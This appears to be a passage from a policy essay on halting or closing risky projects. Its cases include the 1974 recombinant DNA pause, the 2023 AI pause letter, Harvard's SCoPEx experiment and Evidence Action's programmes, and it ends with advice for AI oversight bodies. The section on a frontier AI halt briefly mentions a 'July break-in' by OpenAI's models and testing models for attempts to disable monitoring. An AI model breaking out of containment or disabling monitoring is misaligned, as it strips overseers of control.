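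Control of funding also helps. Most American biologists needed the NIH's money, so the agency could enforce the 1976 guidelines and the 2014 pause without a new law. But the original halt in 1974 held even though nobody enforced it. Grace attributes much of this to informal social pressure, and the threat of legislation may also have helped.

A halt is also easier to maintain if others can see the work. Academic biologists build their careers by publishing, and an experiment that broke a halt would be hard to publish without damaging their reputation. He Jiankui kept his experiment largely secret until the twins were born. He needed only a small team, some embryos and willing patients, so there was little for outsiders to notice.

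Finally, people are more willing to wait when they know what they are waiting for. The scientists who paused their work in 1974 expected a meeting within months, and the virus researchers who paused in 2014 were waiting for a review process. Researchers who stop for seven months because they expect to resume may refuse to stop for good, so fewer would probably obey a permanent ban than these cases suggest.

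### What a handful of cases cannot prove

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, wrote in 2015 that a couple of examples were too few to draw any conclusions about how well the Asilomar process works (Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*). Six cases are not much better, partly because the helpful features tend to occur together. The recombinant DNA halt involved a small field, a dominant funder, visible work and a clear way to end it, so we can't tell which of these mattered most, or whether the halt held mainly because it was short.

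The cases are not independent either. The scientists who called for a ban on heritable editing modelled it on Asilomar, and some had taken part in the earlier halt. A halt also looks more successful than it was if people broke it in secret.

We also can't tell from compliance how much work moved elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories run 20 projects and foreign laboratories run 10. The United States halts its 20 projects, and three years later foreign laboratories run 16. The halt moved six projects abroad, or 30% of the 20, only if foreign laboratories would otherwise have stayed at 10. If they would have grown to 14 anyway, it moved two, or 10%. The official notices on the 2014 pause concern American funding, so we can't use them to make this comparison.

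An oversight body therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of the stopped work rivals would take up, but the cases are evidence against assuming that the share is always close to 100%. In 1974, scientists around the world could have used the halt to get ahead of their competitors, and apparently none did.

### The 2023 letter on AI

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Developers would use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including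 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and Google released Gemini in December. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that summer. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

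The pause proposed in the letter would have affected companies differently. OpenAI had the most capable model, so it would have had to stop at once, while its rivals could have kept training until they reached GPT-4's level. OpenAI could reasonably have seen the six-month pause as time for its competitors to catch up. There was also no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train the model.

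Most of the signatories did not run the projects they wanted to stop, which is perhaps the biggest difference from 1974. A closer parallel would have been a letter from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic announcing that they had already stopped and inviting others to do the same.

The letter may still have done some good by drawing attention to the risks, but its influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had made AI a major political subject a few months earlier.

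### Whether a halt on frontier AI could hold in 2026

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Heritable editing | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people able to do the work | Yes, though the number was growing | No | Yes for training the largest models |
| Somebody controls the funding or supplies | Yes, mainly the NIH | Partly | Not the funding, but possibly the chips |
| Others can see the work | Mostly | No | Partly |
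| A clear exit | Yes | No | No |

The small number of developers is the strongest reason to think that halting frontier AI research could reduce the danger rather than move it. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, can afford to train the most capable models. They are fewer than the laboratories that could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and few enough for their leaders to negotiate directly. But the number may grow as training methods become more efficient, so a halt would probably need stricter rules the longer it lasted.

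No funder has the position in AI that the NIH had in biology. AI companies raise money from many investors, most of whom want the work to continue. Biologists who complied with the 1974 halt lost some time, whereas a company such as Anthropic would still owe suppliers enormous sums for computers it had stopped using for training. Social pressure alone cannot be relied on to overcome losses that large.

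The nearest substitute for the NIH is whoever controls the supply of advanced chips. A handful of firms design and make most of these chips, and governments already restrict their export. A government could require developers to obey a halt in order to get new chips, much as the NIH attached conditions to its grants. This would not affect the chips developers already own, so it would work slowly unless inspectors could also check how those were being used.

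Those checks would be difficult. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need special monitoring equipment or access to the companies' records. Researchers could also keep improving training methods on a small scale during a halt, then use them to advance quickly once the halt ended.

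A clear exit may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI could restart its paused work on Astra within weeks because it wrote the conditions itself, but several rivals would have to agree on what counts as safe enough. Such an agreement would probably have to address Guttinger's two conditions. The first is that containment works, and the July break-in by OpenAI's models suggests that AI containment is not yet as reliable as containment in the biologists' laboratories.

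The second condition, that contained experiments can answer the safety question, holds for some dangers but not others. Researchers can test today's models in containment for hacking skills or attempts to disable monitoring. But if a danger appears only in more capable models, developers can't study it directly without training one, which the halt would forbid. Contained experiments also can't directly test for harms that arise only when millions of people use a model.

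A workable halt could therefore begin with a limit on capability or computing power and raise it in steps. Developers would study each new level in containment, and outside evaluators would decide whether to allow the next. The NIH similarly loosened its 1976 guidelines as evidence accumulated. For AI, the agreement should also state what would make the limit permanent, because developers who have spent years preparing for the next step will be reluctant to accept that it may never come.

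## Whether people count an ending as success

People can agree on every fact about an ending and still disagree about whether it was a success, because they judge it by different standards, of which five are common.

| Yardstick | What people ask | An ending that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Mission achieved | Is the job done? | A campaign closes after winning the law it wanted |
| Harm avoided | Would continuing have hurt people? | Doctors stop giving patients a dangerous drug |
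| Better use of money | Could the money do more elsewhere? | A charity moves its budget to a programme that helps more people |
| Fair process | Did the people affected have a say? | A board hears from residents before it votes |
| Survival | Does the organisation still exist? | A company drops one project and carries on |

People who judge an organisation by whether it survives will see its closure as a failure, whatever the reason. Sweet Briar's former students wanted their college to survive, and OpenAI's staff were partly defending their company when they threatened to leave in 2023. An AI oversight body that ends a project should expect people to judge the ending by all five yardsticks at once.

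### The experiment that Harvard's researchers gave up

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, planned an outdoor experiment called SCoPEx to study how such particles behave. A balloon would release about a kilogram of material roughly 20 kilometres up, then fly back through the plume and measure it. In the Salata Institute's *Frank Keutsch’s case for cautious curiosity on climate intervention* (2025), Keutsch compares this to watching a drop of ink spread through an Olympic swimming pool.

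In 2019 Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment should go ahead, and on what conditions. Its hardest decision concerned a flight planned for June 2021 over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, which would have tested the balloon's equipment without releasing any particles. The researchers promised not to fly unless the committee formally recommended it.

Calma reports in *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* that most of the committee at first thought the flight could go ahead if it raised no significant environmental concerns. Members disagreed about whether anyone needed to consult the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region. Then the Saami Council, which represents them, wrote to demand that the researchers cancel. The committee recommended suspending test flights until the Swedish public had been properly involved. Fountain and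 Flavelle (2021) report that the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, called off the flight in agreement with the committee. In a statement from the Keutsch Group, the researchers said they fully supported the recommendation.

The researchers suspended SCoPEx themselves; the committee neither ordered nor recommended its end. Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers told the committee in August 2023, but the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) dated the message to late 2023. On 18 March 2024, Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report and ended its work the same day. Frumkin and Peng write in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that the report still explained how the experiment could proceed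 if somebody revived it.

Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* quotes Keutsch as saying it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". The committee may still have influenced him. One project leader told Nature that the team had struggled with media attention and with the committee's calls for broad public engagement. Sikina Jinnah, the committee's co-chair, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that she and some other members would have needed to see more work on engagement before recommending that the project go ahead. An advisory body can apparently make a project harder to continue without deciding that it should end.

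Disbanding the SCoPEx Advisory Committee made sense because it had nothing left to oversee, but geoengineering research at Harvard continued under another programme. In its closing statement, the committee asked the university to set up new oversight if it pursued such research, though the committee could no longer check whether Harvard did so.

### Who thought the ending was a success

Opponents of the solar geoengineering experiment celebrated its end. The Saami Council welcomed the decision and hoped it would set a precedent for including Indigenous peoples. In Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), a campaigner from Friends of the Earth International counted it among "two important victories" for climate justice. These groups cared about consent, but many also believed small experiments would lead to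 dangerous large-scale use, so they saw stopping one as preventing harm.

By that second measure, they won less than it first appeared. The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard’s Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* (2024) acknowledged that Harvard's wider research would go on. Keith had also moved to the University of Chicago in 2023. Gelles's *This Scientist Has a Risky Plan to Cool Earth. There’s Growing Interest* (2024) reports that he could hire ten full-time faculty members there for a geoengineering programme that might cost as much as $100 million.

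The committee's members gave mixed verdicts, mostly about the process. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, the other co-chair, Talati (2024), called some aspects a success because future overseers could build on the committee's guidance. But she thought Harvard had created the committee too late, when the experiment had been under way for a few years. Louise Bedsworth, a former chair, admitted in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the process was messy and slow and that the public engagement never happened, but she warned against dismissing the work for those reasons. Members naturally value a framework they wrote, but they were frank about its problems. In the Science article *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, ten of them (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues,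 2024) described the tensions and argued that standard rules set up before a project starts could reduce them.

The two lead researchers drew different lessons. Keith thought the experiment was worth doing but "got blown out of proportion". Speaking about the cancelled Swedish flight, he told Gelles that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Keutsch was still arguing for small, transparent studies in September 2025.

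Keith's reaction worried Bedsworth, who feared that other researchers would also become more secretive. There is some sign of this in Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, which observes that the public has pushed back against visible experiments while similar efforts advance "in less visible settings". Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's geoengineering programme, told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible ones. Make Sunsets, a start-up that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, is one example. But it began before Harvard's team suspended SCoPEx, so the ending cannot have caused those launches.

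AI companies could react as Keith did. If one company gave its overseers full information and they used it to end a project, managers elsewhere might share less. An oversight body should therefore have a right to information, so that it does not depend on the managers' goodwill.

### A charity that closed its own programme

The decision to end No Lean Season was mainly about how best to use money. Evidence Action, a charity that tests aid programmes and expands the promising ones, ran it in Bangladesh, where farm labourers have little work in the months before the harvest and many families skip meals. The programme offered households an interest-free loan of about $20 for a bus ticket to a place with jobs. In 2014, the offer raised the share of people who made the trip from 34% to 77%, according to NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed*.

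Evidence Action expanded the programme from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to a summary of Vox's *A charity just admitted that its program wasn’t working*. The number of households offered a loan rose from 16,268 to 158,155. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, added the programme to its short list of top charities that November.

A large randomised trial then found that the 2017 loans had not led more people to migrate. Mushfiq Mobarak, the Yale economist who had the original idea, suspected that loan officers stopped offering loans once they had reached their targets. The keenest people would have accepted first, and they were going to migrate anyway. Severe flooding may also have contributed, or the programme may not work on a large scale.

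GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains that GiveWell had expected the programme to cause 80% as much extra migration as its most successful trial, and lowered that to 40% after the result. This halved the estimated benefit per dollar. GiveWell had rated the programme at about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash, so halving that would make it about two and a half times. GiveWell removed the programme from its list of top charities in 2018 with Evidence Action's agreement, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it while running one more trial.

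Evidence Action had promised to keep testing its programmes and shut down any that had no impact. But it closed No Lean Season in June 2019, before the new trial had reported. That February, it had heard allegations that its local partner's government approval was forged and that an official had asked for a bribe, and it ended the partnership. Investigators could not corroborate any bribe, although the partner did not fully cooperate. In *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, Evidence Action estimated that rebuilding with a new partner could take one or two years, and concluded that its staff could do more good elsewhere.

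The disappointing trial alone had not been enough to close the programme. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that losing the partner "tipped the balance". GiveWell agreed with the decision but refused to call the programme "bad" or "ineffective", and Evidence Action stressed that migration loans might still work. Both organisations could therefore count the closure as a success without deciding whether the programme had failed.

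The Global Innovation Fund, which had granted $2,571,210 to test the programme, was more concerned with how people had handled the money. According to its *No Lean Season*, the fund suspended its funding after learning of the allegations and of a brick kiln accident that killed five people from households that had received the loans. (Evidence Action said the accident did not drive its decision to close the programme.) The fund then used its right to audit the spending. GiveWell thought that some misconduct is likely in any large programme and that results matter more, but that view is harder to take for a donor that answers for public money.

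GiveWell's leftover donations went to Evidence Action's deworming programme. GiveWell planned to recommend that a large foundation cut its next grant to the programme by the same amount, so that the programme would not receive more than it needed. The local partner still held some of the loan money and had not agreed to return it.

None of these organisations reported in their announcements what the labourers thought. A family in Bangladesh that had used the loan gained nothing from knowing that its share of the money might treat a child for worms in another country.

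### Ending support for a programme that still helps people

The same conflict arose on a larger scale with Dispensers for Safe Water, another Evidence Action programme, which installs chlorine dispensers at rural water points. GiveWell funded it in 2022. Early results from a separate study, and Evidence Action's own review in Kenya, later suggested that far fewer people were using the chlorine than routine checks had shown.

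An independent survey that GiveWell commissioned in Uganda and Malawi found about 2 million users, not 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026. Five or six problems contributed to the error. For example, Evidence Action's own staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which takes some judgement, and they may have read the results too favourably.

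GiveWell decided not to renew its support in the two countries. It said the dispensers still helped people but the money could do much more elsewhere. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and shrinking it in Uganda and Kenya, with 24 months to support communities and pass the work to governments where possible.

Suppose a grant gives 100 families clean water, and the same money could serve 150 families equally well in another region. Moving the grant would help 50 more families in total, but the original 100 would lose their supply. A donor who cares only about the total would call that a success. The 100 families would have good reason to disagree, and a long transition would address only part of their complaint.

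GiveWell still thinks its 2022 grant was right given the evidence it had, but it regrets not paying for independent checks sooner. All its recent safe water grants include an outside survey. AI oversight bodies face a similar problem if a company's own staff run the tests and interpret unclear results, even if everyone is honest.

### Two organisations that reached their goals

In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt, who was disabled by what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the organisation now called the March of Dimes to fight the disease. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine research and an enormous field trial in 1954. The next year, researchers announced that the vaccine worked, and American polio cases fell sharply.

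The organisation could have closed, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects, and it later added premature birth. The sociologist David Sills, who had studied its volunteers for his book *The Volunteers* (1957), had thought it could take on new goals.

The March of Dimes kept an unusually good network of volunteers and fundraisers, which would have taken years to rebuild. Its later work included campaigns to persuade women to take folic acid, which prevents some serious birth defects. But its leaders had jobs to protect, and many donors had given money to defeat polio. Polio continued to paralyse children in other countries long after 1958, so whether the original mission was complete depended on whether it covered only the United States.

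Freedom to Marry took the opposite course. Evan Wolfson founded the group in 2003 to win the right to marry for same-sex couples throughout the United States. The Supreme Court recognised that right in June 2015. The group then spent some months winding down and recording what it had learned, and closed early the next year.

This was easier because the group had one goal, which a court could grant on a particular day, and because other gay rights organisations were ready to continue related work. In 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the court should reconsider its ruling, and Congress responded by passing the Respect for Marriage Act, which protects same-sex marriages under federal law even if the court overturns the ruling. Because the other organisations existed, supporters could campaign for the act without reviving Freedom to Marry.

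Both choices were defensible, but only Freedom to Marry's leaders had made it clear beforehand what would count as finishing.

### How often nonprofits close because they have finished

Researchers have no reliable figure for how many nonprofits close because they completed their mission. *Tales from the Grave* (Mark Hager, Joseph Galaskiewicz and colleagues, 1996) examined how people from closed nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul explained the closures. Their explanations included completing the mission, as well as more familiar problems with money and people. But the study covered only one metropolitan area, and former leaders may prefer saying they finished the job to saying they ran out of money.

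National records do not show whether people count an ending as success. When a large American charity closes, it must report on its tax return who received its assets, but not why it closed. Many small groups disappear without filing anything. In 2011 the tax authorities removed about 275,000 organisations from the list of tax-exempt groups for not filing for three years, and most of them had probably already stopped operating.

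Evidence Action offers a small but unusually candid example. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* describes four programmes that it ended or chose not to expand:

- No Lean Season had a disappointing trial and lost its partner.
- A Kenyan scheme in which young volunteers taught reading ran short of funding.
- A nutrition campaign for mothers had an inconclusive evaluation.
- HIV lessons for schoolgirls in Botswana showed no clear benefit.

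Evidence Action said it hoped to leave a programme one day because the problem had been solved, but acknowledged that it had not yet done so. Four cases prove little about other charities, but they suggest that an AI oversight body should prepare for an ending with unclear evidence and unhappy partners, because a clear success is unlikely.

### What the public says about halting AI

Americans' answers to polls about slowing or stopping AI depend heavily on the question. YouGov asked about a pause a few days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording later in April. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked broader questions in 2025.

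| Survey | American adults asked | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Keeping safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
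| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

More people supported a pause than opposed it even with the neutral wording, so the support is probably real. But the two 2023 polls differed by 18 percentage points, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, and its 64% combines people who want an ending, in the form of a permanent ban, with people who only want to wait.

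None of these surveys asked whether a particular company should close, or whether people would give up a product they use. Someone could want superhuman AI delayed and still be angry to lose a chatbot that helps with their work. The surveys also came before the security incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. An oversight body could cite the surveys as evidence that many Americans accept caution in principle, but not as evidence that the public would approve of a specific closure.

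### Why avoided harm is hard to credit

After an oversight body ends a project, the public cannot learn by waiting whether the project was dangerous, because an ended project causes no harm either way.

Suppose an oversight body thinks there is a 50% chance that its project is dangerous. A dangerous project has a 20% chance of a serious accident each year, and a safe one has none. If the project continues for a year without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. After ten years without one, it falls to about 10%. If the body ends the project instead, the chance stays at 50%, because a closed project cannot have an accident whether or not it was dangerous.

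The same numbers show why directors may prefer to continue. The risk of an accident in the first year is 10% (half of 20%), so directors who continue the project will look right nine times out of ten at the end of that year, even if a 10% risk of catastrophe was far too high. Directors who end it will be blamed at once for lost jobs and products, and may never be able to show what they prevented.

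Doctors could tell that the polio vaccine worked because they knew how many people usually caught the disease, and because some children in the trial received a placebo. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes. The closest comparison may be a rival that continues similar work. If the rival has an accident, the directors who ended their project will look wise, but the harm will have happened anyway. If the rival has no accident, critics will say that ending the project was unnecessary, although the rival may have taken more care or been lucky.

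### What to publish before an ending

Observers cannot judge an ending by what did not happen, so an oversight body should give them something else to judge it by. In its parting advice, the SCoPEx committee advised Harvard to set out "clear criteria and decision points" for any launch. A body that might end an AI project could likewise publish its criteria for closure, its forecasts, and its plans for what the project would leave behind.

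| Published beforehand | What others could check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Results that would lead to an ending, and dates for reviewing them | Whether the body kept to its criteria or changed them once it saw the results |
| Forecasts of test results, costs and rivals' behaviour | Whether the body's judgement is usually good |
| A plan for the models, data and remaining money | Whether anything dangerous reached a new owner |
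| A plan for staff and users | Whether people had the notice and help they were promised |

The criteria should allow for unplanned events. Evidence Action expected a second trial to decide No Lean Season's future, then lost its partner before the results came in. An AI oversight body could say in advance what it would do if a key supplier withdrew or its outside evaluator resigned during a review.

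Forecasts are useful only if somebody can check them. Once the project ends, nobody can check "There is a 10% chance of an accident if we continue", but they can still check "There is an 80% chance that another company will release a similar model within a year". One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If the other company releases the model, the 80% forecast scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and if it does not, the forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One forecast shows very little, so the body should make them routinely, for example before every major safety test. Outsiders would then know how far to trust its estimates by the time it had to decide whether to end the project.

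Publishing all this could worry staff and lenders and show thieves where the company keeps its models. The body could instead publish the general criteria and file the sensitive details with a regulator. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the body later released the document, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the body had not rewritten its criteria to fit the decision.
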